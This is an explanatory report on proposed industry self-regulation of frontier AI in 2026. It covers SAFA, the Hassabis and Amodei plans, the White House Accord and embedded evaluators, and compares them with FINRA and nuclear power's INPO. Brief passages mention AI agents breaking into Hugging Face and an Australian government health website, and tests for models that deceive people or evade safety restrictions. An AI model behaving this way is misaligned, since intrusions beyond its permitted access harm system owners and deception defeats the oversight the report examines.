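# Industry self-regulation for frontier AI: the record in other sectors and the dispute over who sets the terms

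## What industry self-regulation is and how governments oversee it

The companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, want a private body to set safety standards for them. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nuclear power, stockbroking, chemicals and several other industries have had such bodies for decades. Their history can help show when an industry that polices itself is held accountable, and how much that depends on government.

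### The vocabulary

Self-regulation means that an industry makes rules for itself, monitors whether its firms follow them, or disciplines the firms that do not. For example, the restaurants in a small town regulate themselves when their owners agree on a hygiene code and inspect one another's kitchens. In the Australian Treasury's *Types of self-regulation in consumer markets in Australia*, a government taskforce described a range from a simple code of ethics to schemes with codes as precise as legislation and procedures for resolving customer disputes.

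A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private body that makes and enforces rules for its members. If the restaurant owners' association hires an inspector and fines members for dirty cold rooms, it is an SRO. US securities law uses the term only for bodies that register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the securities markets, and work under its supervision. The best-known example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokers.

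So a call for "an SRO for AI" may or may not include government oversight. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asked for a body under federal oversight in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, whereas The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes a plan to go ahead without federal oversight.

A public overseer is the government agency that can review, reject or replace what a self-regulatory body does. The town's health department is a public overseer if it can strike out the restaurant owners' rule that a cold room needs cleaning once a year. Delegation means that a government gives a regulatory task to a private body or to company employees, while the agency keeps final responsibility. The health department delegates when it lets each head chef fill in the official hygiene form, but it still has to answer to the town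 when diners fall ill.

A backstop is the government's power to impose its own rules or penalties if self-regulation fails. The restaurant owners know that after one bad outbreak the town will send its own inspectors, and that alone may lead them to clean more carefully. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, named the prospect of direct regulation as one thing that can motivate an SRO, in *The Use of Audited Self-Regulation as a Regulatory Technique* (1994).

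Accountability is a company's duty to explain its conduct to someone who can check the explanation and impose consequences. For example, a restaurant owner who says the fridge broke only last night is accountable only if the inspector can both check that claim against the temperature log and close the kitchen.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it oversees rather than the public. For example, a health inspector might pass a restaurant's kitchen without opening the fridge because he hopes to manage the restaurant next year. An industry can capture a private regulator or the government agency that oversees it. If the agency is captured, it can no longer be relied on to correct the private regulator's failures.

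### Four arrangements, from the least public control to the most

The Australian Treasury's *Approaches to promoting and coordinating industry self-regulation* describes government as a stakeholder in self-regulation schemes and also as their developer, promoter and monitor. Accountability depends most on how much power an agency has over the rules and the firms, and the four main arrangements differ in how much they give it.

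The loosest form of self-regulation is a code that firms write through their trade association and promise to follow, with no government agency approving the text or checking compliance. Responsible Care, the safety programme that chemical makers run through their trade associations, is the usual example. General law still applies to the firms, but the code is enforced only if the association is willing to enforce it. An association can ordinarily do no more than expel a stubborn member, which can then stay in business without following the code.

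A voluntary body can also work beside a strong public regulator. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities founded after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, inspects its members' plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, inspects the same plants, licenses them and can shut them down. The NRC does not have to approve INPO's standards, but a utility that ignores INPO still answers to the NRC. BBB National Programs' *Why Industry Self-Regulation Thrives, Even in Highly Regulated Sectors* argues for this arrangement in general, calling self-regulation "a strategic complement" to government action. BBB National Programs has an interest in the claim because it runs self-regulatory programmes, but the description fits nuclear power reasonably well.

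Public control is much tighter where an agency must approve a private body's rules. ACUS used the term "audited self-regulation" for arrangements in which Congress or an agency gives a private organisation the power to implement and enforce the law, while the agency keeps its own powers of action and review. Section 19 of the Securities Exchange Act, in the U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*, sets out the procedure for exchanges and FINRA.

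An SRO that wants to change a rule files the text with the SEC. The SEC publishes it, takes comments and has 45 days from publication to approve the change, disapprove it or open proceedings. It can take another 45 days if it gives reasons or the SRO agrees. If the SEC misses the deadline, the law treats the change as approved. Some changes, including new fees and interpretations of existing rules, take effect on filing, but the SEC can suspend them during the next 60 days.

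The SEC can also add to or delete from an SRO's rules by making a rule of its own, without waiting for a filing. It can review the final penalties an SRO imposes and affirm, cancel or reduce them, or send the case back, but the review provision does not let it increase them. This review protects members from a harsh SRO. If an SRO instead fails without reasonable excuse to enforce the rules, the SEC can censure it, restrict its activities, suspend its registration for up to twelve months or revoke it. The SEC can also remove directors who failed in the same way, and it can expel a member who wilfully broke the law without needing the SRO's agreement. *Double Deference in Administrative Law* describes a similar arrangement in US derivatives markets, where the Commodity Futures Trading Commission oversees the National Futures Association.

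On paper, governments have the most control when company employees perform an agency's checks. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises employees of aircraft makers to make some of the findings it needs to certify a new aircraft. The agency writes the rules, chooses which tasks to delegate and can take them back. But the aircraft maker pays the people who do the checking, and the agency needs staff who know enough to notice a bad finding.

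ACUS similarly demanded that any agency delegating to a private organisation have the expertise and money to audit the work. The US government would start with little capacity to do this for AI. Its testing centre receives $10 million a year and has no permanent head, as the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November.

### Three senses of "voluntary"

People call many of these regimes voluntary, which can mean three things. A firm may be free not to join. A member may be free not to follow the rules. Or a member may have to follow the rules but be free to refuse the penalty for breaking them.

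Joining a regime, following its rules and accepting its penalties can each be voluntary or compulsory. Nobody has to join a tennis club, but members must obey its rules. A member who refuses to pay a fine can usually escape it by resigning. Large companies on the London Stock Exchange must report against the UK Corporate Governance Code, but they may depart from a provision if they explain why. US brokers who deal with the public generally must belong to FINRA and obey its rules, and FINRA can fine them or bar them from the industry. Yet FINRA is a private body, so knowing that a regime is private is little help in judging whether it is voluntary.

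*Beyond Training* (2026), a study of AI governance, points out that a voluntary self-regulatory body can bind its members but not a company that stays outside or someone who modifies a model that anyone may download. ACUS would allow audited self-regulation only where the private organisation, alone or together with others, has jurisdiction over every regulated firm.

A government can order firms to join a self-regulatory scheme, or it can bring them in indirectly. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that requiring AI developers to carry insurance, ideally from an insurer they jointly own, would in effect force them into a self-regulatory regime. The insurer would then set the safety conditions.

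A voluntary regime can become mandatory in stages. Hassabis proposed that developers at first choose whether to submit their models for review, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The White House Accord, a September 2026 agreement on internal controls and outside audits, is more fully voluntary. Six companies chose to sign it, and President Trump described what they would do next as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

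### The usual reasons and the usual worries

Defenders of self-regulation usually start by pointing to the industry's expertise. People inside an industry know how its equipment behaves and what shortcuts it takes, and ACUS cited their "more detailed knowledge" as a reason regulation might work better with their involvement. In AI, the gap in expertise between companies and regulators is wide. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* calls people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way the scarcest resource, and notes that this expertise has been concentrating in private companies.

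A private body can also revise a standard whenever its members agree, and BBB National Programs argues that such systems respond faster than regulatory processes. Hassabis envisions revisions as often as every quarter. Requiring an agency to approve each change would lose some of this speed, as the SEC's 45-day review period suggests, so there is some trade-off between speed and public control.

The remaining argument is that members' fees save taxpayers money and a private employer can pay salaries that a government cannot. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends hybrid bodies partly because they could compete with a lucrative industry for staff and still have public enforcement power behind them. ACUS accepted the saving to the agency as a benefit, provided that enforcement did not suffer.

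Collections of success stories are weak evidence for any of these claims. The OECD's *Industry Self Regulation*, for instance, has 23 case studies from consumer markets, but most had no independent evaluation, and the set leaves out areas where self-regulation did not work.

Critics worry first that the rules will be weak, because firms can write rules that they already meet. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) makes this complaint about the AI ethics principles of the late 2010s, which were not binding and were often too abstract to guide a decision. It quotes the scholar Ben Wagner's warning against "ethics washing", in which companies take up ethics as an easy way to avoid regulation. Funding can weaken standards too. The Council on Foreign Relations specialists compare a testing body funded by AI companies with the credit-rating agencies before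 the 2008 financial crisis, which took their fees from the issuers of the securities they rated.

Good rules may still go unenforced. All firms gain when the public trusts their industry, even those that skimp on safety, so a purely self-interested firm will let the others pay for it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* calls this a classic free-rider problem. The private body's staff also have to discipline the firms that pay them. Even in the securities industry, where the SEC oversees the SROs, the agency has questioned whether the system is fair and efficient as conflicts of interest have grown, according to the CFA Institute's *Self-Regulation in Today's Securities Markets*.

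The Freedom of Information Act gives the public a right to see many records of federal agencies, but it does not ordinarily extend to private bodies. ACUS wanted Congress to give the public the same access to an SRO's regulatory records as it would have under the Act if the SRO were an agency. Secrecy also limits outside testers of AI models, who see a model only when its developer allows it, and usually under a non-disclosure agreement.

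Finally, a private regulator can shut out its members' rivals. Established firms may write standards that newcomers cannot afford to meet, or refuse them membership. Under securities law, the SEC can order an SRO to admit an applicant if the refusal places an unnecessary burden on competition. In September 2026, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, raised the same concern about AI companies. He warned of "moat digging" after the head of Anthropic asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety (Fladgate, *AI Round-Up*, 2026).

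### Five questions to put to any such body

1. Who writes the rules? The answer may be the firms, an agency, or the firms subject to an agency's veto. Outsiders on the board matter if they can outvote the industry. At FINRA public governors must outnumber industry representatives, though their own conflicts of interest may shift over time.
2. Who pays? Members who can withhold their fees have a hold over the body that they lose when the law obliges them to pay.
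3. What happens to a violator? It may receive a private letter or a fine, or lose its membership or its licence. Much depends on whether it can go on trading afterwards.
4. What can the public see? A body may publish its rules and yet keep its inspection results and the names of offenders to itself.
5. What can the government do if the body fails? The SEC can rewrite an SRO's rules or revoke its registration under powers it already holds. Faced with a failed trade association code, a government may have to pass a law first.

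## The self-regulatory bodies proposed for frontier AI in 2026

Frontier AI developers already had one joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, when 2026 began. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded it in July 2023 to work together on safety, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum is funded by its members and publishes reports on good practice, such as how to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Since 2025, its members have also had an agreement to warn one another of vulnerabilities and threats.

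Those reports are not binding. The Forum does not inspect its members and cannot fine them, and no government agency approves its work. Outsiders can read the reports but not the warnings that members exchange. On all five questions, the Forum resembles a trade association with a code of good practice, and it has never claimed to be a regulator.

In the summer of 2026, the heads of three of these companies each published a plan for something stronger. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared the plans by the older institution each was modeled on. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted an equivalent of the FAA, the aviation regulator, and Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, wanted an equivalent of FINRA. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a US-led international forum, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries as well as companies and could deny frontier models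 to those that did not comply.

All three proposals would have outsiders test frontier models before the public can use them. They differ on who makes the final decision when a model does badly.

### Amodei's plan: the government can block a release

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on 10 June 2026, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Although he sees government as slow, he asks for binding law rather than a private body. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he considers existing transparency laws too weak and wants AI developers to face the kind of testing that makers of cars, aircraft and drugs face.

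Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that Amodei called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" in four areas of risk, including cybersecurity and biological weapons. A private laboratory, rather than civil servants, could therefore test a model and report that it gives dangerous help with a virus. The government would then decide how to respond, and could block the release or order the developer to withdraw a model already on sale. Just Security and other commentators treated Amodei's essay as a call for regulation in the ordinary sense, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block 'dangerous'* (2026) judged it far more aggressive than most proposals.

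OpenAI had published its own framework eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the main difference is that OpenAI's outside evaluator could not block a deployment. It also notes that OpenAI's scheme depends on risk thresholds and assessment bodies that mostly do not exist yet, and that policymakers would have to build much of this. Amodei's plan would require them to build at least as much, and it would also need an act of Congress, because no federal agency has authority over AI models comparable to the FAA's over aircraft.

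The government stopped a release that same month without any such system. It placed export controls on Anthropic's most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic temporarily disabled them. The company then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return with no established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. To avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted.

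In early 2026, a developer could suppose that without a regulator it would release its models when it liked. By July, after these two episodes, it knew that officials might intervene anyway, at short notice and on unpredictable grounds. This gives developers a commercial reason to want a standing body with known tests, whatever they think about safety.

### Hassabis's plan: a private body under federal oversight

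Hassabis called the government's intervention "a bit of a wake-up call" when he presented his plan on 14 July. He proposed a standards body that would review frontier models for up to 30 days before release. The industry would provide most of its funding, and the federal government would oversee it.

The composition of the board matters because the money comes from the industry. In his essay, Hassabis asked only for a board that "includes" independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download. A board with two independents and nine company executives would meet that description. In his interview with Axios, he went further and described a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. Representatives of industry, government and open-source developers would fill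 the other seats.

The body would also decide whom it regulates. It would choose benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do, and classify any model that scored above certain thresholds as frontier-class. A university's small model would be exempt. A Chinese model that anyone can download would be covered if it scored high enough, although it is hard to see how an American body would make the developer hand the model over 30 days early. The thresholds would rise as models improve, so whoever sets them could bring a competitor under the rules or leave it out.

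Federal agencies and the US national laboratories would help test the models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology. Other tests would look for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get round its safety restrictions. At first the body would develop these tests in consultation with the companies whose models are being tested. Because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to answer them, Hassabis wanted the body to build up enough expertise to write secret tests of its own.

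A developer could refuse to take part without penalty until the scheme became compulsory. Hassabis hoped companies would join for the prestige, because being tested would mark them as belonging to the frontier. The scheme would also encourage, but not require, companies to vet key staff, secure their internal systems and publish model cards, which describe how a model works and how it performed in tests. He did not say whether the body would publish its own findings.

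Hassabis wrote that compulsory review "could quickly follow" once the tests had proved themselves. He did not say who would decide whether they had, or what law would let a private body keep a product off the market. FINRA can bar a broker because the Securities Exchange Act gives it the authority. An AI body would presumably need similar legislation, so the speed of the voluntary stage is a poor guide to how soon mandatory review would begin.

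Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough. This is the most ambitious and least developed part of his plan. He did not say how serious the danger would have to be, or what would happen to a company that kept training its next model while its rivals waited. An agreement among competitors to hold back products could also break antitrust law, which is why Amodei later asked for a waiver.

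Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the plan, and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent", Axios reported. Hassabis had spent months briefing other companies, the Trump administration and European officials, and wanted the body to be working before the end of the year.

### The Treasury's plan and the order that stalled

The administration was already considering something similar. In the week of Hassabis's essay, Eastland and Cook reported for Bloomberg that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, much as FINRA does. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the proposal, but President Trump had not yet seen it.

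Wall Street had a role in this plan that it did not have in the others. Banks worried that AI models could help attackers break into their systems, and technology companies were tired of improvised government orders. Bessent's regulator would give both industries a larger role in setting safety standards. Including the banks is useful because they would have reason to object to a weak standard that could hurt them. But they might care much less about a biological risk than about a threat to their own networks.

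Much of the design was missing. Eastland and Cook could not establish what kinds of tests would be required, who would fund the regulator or what the SEC would do. The SEC was also an odd choice of overseer. It supervises brokers and stock exchanges, but it has no particular expertise in judging whether a model can design a pathogen, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was then a public company.

The White House drafted an executive order for a regulator run jointly by government and industry, but the order stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, wrote that it failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a summary of the reporting for a Chinese financial news site, attributed the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Both may be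 right, since the two men's opposition would have made it easier for officials who already disliked the idea to resist it.

According to 李, the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. If so, the government declined, for the time being, to provide the federal oversight the companies had asked for. This account favors the companies, and it comes from unnamed people familiar with the talks, some of whom may work for those companies.

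### SAFA: the plan without a public overseer

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already been discussing a standards body when Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September, as The Information reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with the other two.

Breaches by OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had made the matter more urgent. In July a group of them broke into the software repository Hugging Face during a security test. OpenAI agents also got into an Australian government health website, and the Australian government called the company's disclosure inadequate.

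On 24 September The Information reported the plan for the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. The name was provisional, and the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or in early 2027. Almost everything known about SAFA comes from this one report and other outlets' summaries of it. Stan noted that her publication had not independently verified the report, and OpenAI has confirmed only the general idea of a standards body.

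SAFA would have four main tasks, according to 李:

- It would support outside testing of models before their release.
- It would set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
- It would spell out what companies must do to keep the safety promises they have already made.
- It would decide which firms and individuals are qualified to audit AI developers.

The third task could matter a good deal. A company that has promised to test its models for dangerous capabilities "before deployment" could take deployment to mean a release to its own staff, to fifty business customers, or only to the public. A common definition would let an outsider judge whether the company had kept its promise. However, SAFA's founders would be defining the terms of their own promises and could choose the definition that is easiest to meet.

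Anyone can currently call themselves an AI auditor, and a developer can look for one who is likely to give a favorable assessment. A list of approved auditors would make that harder, unless the companies that run the list also choose auditors for their leniency.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the small testing centre in the Commerce Department, already does some of this work, but some members doubted that it had the resources for increasingly complicated tests and wanted to add to the tests it runs. Nobody had settled how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work. A private body that supplied the staff and computers CAISI lacks could better inform the government's own judgements, but it could also leave the government dependent on the companies for its knowledge of what their models can do.

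SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment, as in Hassabis's plan. Its membership was still undecided. The organisers did not expect Meta or most open-source developers to be in the first round, though the standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. It is unclear how the standards would apply to a company that had not joined. Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and holds that each company should take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Without a law behind it, SAFA could not bind a non-member such as Meta.

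SAFA's powers over its own members were also unclear. Stan reported that the companies had not said how it would enforce anything. Without SEC oversight or a legal duty to belong, SAFA would resemble FINRA mainly in that the industry would fund it and write its rules.

The choice of leaders might make up for a little of this. The working group discussed the former Trump adviser Sriram Krishnan, the former Biden science adviser Arati Prabhakar and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice for senior posts. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. Nobody had formally approached some of these people. A well-known chief executive could embarrass the founders by resigning, but could do so only once.

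As of early December 2026, SAFA appears to be still a plan. A news aggregator carried a report of a formal launch in early October, but no reliable outlet seems to have confirmed it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, five days after the report on SAFA, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI met with Trump and signed the administration's own agreement, the White House Accord. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its formal title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

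The signatories committed to adopting internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended. They also agreed to give the staff in charge enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems, to bring in outside evaluators, and to have an independent committee of each company's board review reports on the controls.

The Accord creates no organisation. Each company writes its own controls, chooses its own auditor and pays for both. Zuckerberg had opposed a regulator but signed the Accord, perhaps because it leaves each company responsible for its own products, as he prefers. He told reporters the Accord was "a start".

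Nobody announced a penalty for breaking the Accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with wrongdoers. Duball noted that he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that ordinarily pursues American companies for deceiving consumers. The Accord therefore lacks a public overseer, at least while Trump is in office, and because he opposes federal AI legislation, the companies have little reason to fear that a law will follow if they regulate themselves badly.

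It did acquire some dates. The administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December, and CNA (2026) carried the White House's list of what they had agreed:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. The companies are also to announce how they will put controls in place to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.
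- By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. They "will aim" to have the independent board committees meet by the same day to review compliance.

Deadlines make a voluntary promise easier to check. On 1 January a journalist can ask each company for the name of its auditor, and a company without one will have to explain why. But the first deadline falls a month before the second, so the companies will hire auditors before they have agreed on the minimum standards to be audited, and probably before SAFA has decided who is qualified. None of the deadlines requires a company to publish what its auditor finds. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, still described the Accord as nonbinding after the meeting.

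In November, OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", along with Canada, France, four other countries and eight more AI companies. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warning of problems and shut down systems that go badly wrong. Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China had not signed. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the call.

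### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers usually see a model for a few weeks near the end of its development, on terms the developer sets. In his essay of 12 September, Amodei proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them permanently, with the same access as employees, to check that the companies follow their own safety practices. Anthropic committed to doing this without waiting for its competitors.

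Embedded evaluators could provide the part of accountability that AI companies most lack, which is someone able to check their explanations. Suppose a company cancels a safety test in March because the model is behind schedule. An ordinary tester who receives the finished model in June may never learn of the cancellation. An embedded evaluator with a desk and an internal account could read the message that cancelled the test and ask why while there was still time to run it.

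The arrangement does less to ensure that failures have consequences. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology as saying that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour by themselves. Someone must set the standards they measure against, someone outside the company must be told of failures, and the company must be required to correct them. Amodei's evaluators would at first measure Anthropic mainly against its own commitments, and they would need its permission to stay. How freely they would be allowed to publish is a separate question.

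In the same week, Musk suggested a cheaper alternative in which the leading American and Chinese companies would test each other's models before release. Competitors have the skill and motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them. A company might also reasonably hesitate to show its newest model to the people most able to copy it.

### Putting the checks into law

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives, would require developers of frontier models to embed outside evaluators in their development work. OpenAI supports it, according to Rubio-Licht, who cited Politico. The Act would combine private and public control, because private evaluators would do the checking under a duty imposed by Congress. Companies that admit evaluators voluntarily can send them away, but the Act would remove that choice, so no company could gain an advantage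 by refusing them.

The bill's prospects were uncertain at best. Trump opposed federal legislation on AI, and Congress had reached an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the recommendations of an earlier House task force on AI, Duball reported.

In its 2025 form, California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection when people sued them for harm. AB 1405, another California bill from that year, called for AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. Both bills resemble SAFA's plan to decide who may audit, but under the bills a public body would keep the list.

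Australia plans to go much further. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the government announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate mandatory protections for every frontier AI company operating in the country. A new regulator would enforce them with "significant penalties", and the AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise. Companies would have to maintain security controls throughout development, allow independent evaluation, publish their safety frameworks and report incidents to the government quickly.

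The Australian duties overlap heavily with the promises in the White House Accord and with SAFA's intended work. Independent evaluation and incident reporting appear in all the discussions. The disagreement is mostly about who can compel a company to do these things, a question that Australia has answered clearly, unlike the American plans. But Australia has not yet published a bill or said which models the law would cover and when it would begin. As a medium-sized market, it may also struggle to hold American companies to terms that their own government does not require.

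The table sets out the main designs as they stood in early December 2026.

| Design | Who sets the standards | What happens to a developer that fails | What government can do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies, as advice | At most, loss of membership | No special powers | Working since 2023 |
| Amodei's testing regime | Government, with third-party testers | Its release is blocked or reversed | Stop the release itself | Proposed June 2026 |
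| Hassabis's standards body | An industry-funded body with independent experts on its board | Nothing at first; later, exclusion from the US market | Oversee the body, with powers not yet specified | Proposed July 2026 |
| Treasury's watchdog | A regulator under the SEC, with industry input | Unclear | Act through the SEC, whose role is unclear | Reported July 2026; a draft order for a joint regulator stalled |
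| SAFA | The founding companies | Not set out | No oversight planned | Planned for late 2026 or early 2027; no confirmed launch |
| White House Accord | Each company for itself | No announced penalty | Agree dates and ask about progress | Signed September 2026; first deadline 31 December |
| Embedded evaluators | Initially the company, through its own commitments | No automatic penalty | Require access, if Congress passes a law | Anthropic committed in September 2026; House proposal pending |
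| Australia's planned law | Government | "Significant penalties" | Enforce the rules through a new regulator | Announced November 2026; no draft bill |

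## Nuclear power: inspection by peers after Three Mile Island

The plan for SAFA leaves open how a body without legal powers would deal with a member that ignored it. The American utilities that run nuclear power plants have faced this problem since 1979. They pay for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and their chief executives sit on its board. INPO has no legal authority over any plant, but it inspects all of them. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, quotes Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), as calling INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

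### The accident and the Kemeny Commission

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open, and cooling water began to drain from the reactor. A light in the control room led the operators to think the valve had closed. Other readings suggested the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were refilling it. About half the core melted. Little radiation escaped, but the reactor never ran again.

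President Carter appointed a twelve-member commission chaired by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The commissioners concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators had let the emergency equipment work. But they put much of the blame on the people who had trained the operators badly and given them confusing procedures.

The industry had also failed to pass on a warning. Eighteen months earlier, a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators there made the same mistake with the emergency cooling, but their reactor was running at low power and they found the open valve in time. An engineer at the manufacturer wanted to alert other plants, but nobody had alerted Three Mile Island by the time its own valve stuck.

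Kemeny's commission also criticised the NRC, for treating compliance with its rules as equivalent to safety. It recommended that the industry "set and police its own standards of excellence", as quoted in *NRC’s Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

The utilities had not waited for this advice. According to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026), they created INPO without federal direction, and the commission then named it as a suitable body to set standards and evaluate plants. But they were under pressure, because after such an accident Congress and the NRC were going to demand changes whatever the industry did.

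### Why competitors would inspect one another

The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, after a phrase that people in the industry used about themselves. Many people know that their nearest power plant is nuclear but not which company runs it, so if a reactor melts down in Ohio, voters in Illinois may want theirs closed, however well it runs. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan set back the plans of American companies and led Germany to speed up its exit from nuclear power.

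The free-rider problem remains despite this shared danger, because a manager who postpones a repair still saves its full cost. But the danger gives all the other companies a strong reason to find out about the delay.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 also gives operators a financial reason to care about safety at each other's plants. The operator of a large reactor must carry $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all large reactors must contribute, whether or not they were at fault. The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) puts the maximum contribution at about $158 million per reactor, plus a surcharge of up to 5 per cent. A company with ten reactors could therefore owe about $1.66 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

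With 95 reactors in the scheme, the insurance and contributions total about $16.3 billion, which is also the limit of the industry's liability. Operators would not have to pay the costs above that limit after a disaster on the scale of Fukushima. Congress would decide what further help to give.

The Act probably matters less to INPO than the operators' shared reputation does. The plant's private insurance covered the claims and legal costs from Three Mile Island, about $71 million, so no other operator had to contribute. But the whole industry still faced stricter rules and a frightened public.

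### One evaluation, step by step

In May 2021, INPO evaluators spent two weeks at Nine Mile Point, a two-reactor plant in New York State. Bradshaw (2021), a union representative there, described the visit in a note to members. His note and INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), which sets out the procedure, together give a fair picture of what happens during an evaluation.

Before a visit, the team studies the plant's performance data. INPO usually sends 15 to 20 people, and it sent 20 to Nine Mile Point. Some are permanent INPO staff, and others are peers who do similar jobs at other utilities, such as senior reactor operators. An industry executive comes along as an adviser. In 2025 INPO expected to borrow about 650 people for short assignments of this kind.

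At the plant, the evaluators observe people at work and watch the control room crew handle simulated emergencies. They examine technical areas such as maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection, and also how managers behave. They compare what they see with performance objectives that INPO and the industry wrote together, which often demand more than federal rules do. For example, even if a cooling pump has passed every test the NRC requires, an evaluator might ask why the mechanics waited three weeks to report its vibration.

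The team then holds an exit meeting with the utility's chief executive to share the plant's rating, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 5 (margin of safety substantially reduced). Evaluators also pass on impressions too subjective for a written report. For instance, a team leader can tell the chief executive that the plant manager does not seem to listen to bad news, before this has caused any measurable trouble.

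Reviewers found five strengths and two areas for improvement at Nine Mile Point. The plant had a rating of 2 at the time and hoped for a 1. Bradshaw described the scale as running from 1 to 4. It also includes a 5, but by 2007 INPO had not given any plant that rating for more than a decade.

After each inspection, the utility receives a written report and must respond with a plan to correct each weakness. The next team checks whether the weaknesses have been corrected. INPO and its members agree not to share the report beyond the utility, INPO and a few others, and members avoid using INPO documents in lawsuits.

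Chief executives do learn about one another's plants, however. At their annual workshop in 1983, INPO gave them a set of indicators for each station, including an overall assessment of its performance. Rees described later meetings at which INPO's president showed them the ratings of all the plants by name. An executive whose plant was rated poorly then had to spend the rest of the conference among people whose businesses he was putting at risk and who knew enough about reactors to see through his excuses.

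A poor rating can also cost a utility money, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer that the utilities own together, takes INPO's evaluations into account when it sets premiums. NEIL covers damage to members' plants and the cost of buying replacement power. Its use of the evaluations gives INPO indirect influence over a plant's licence, because the NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at every reactor site.

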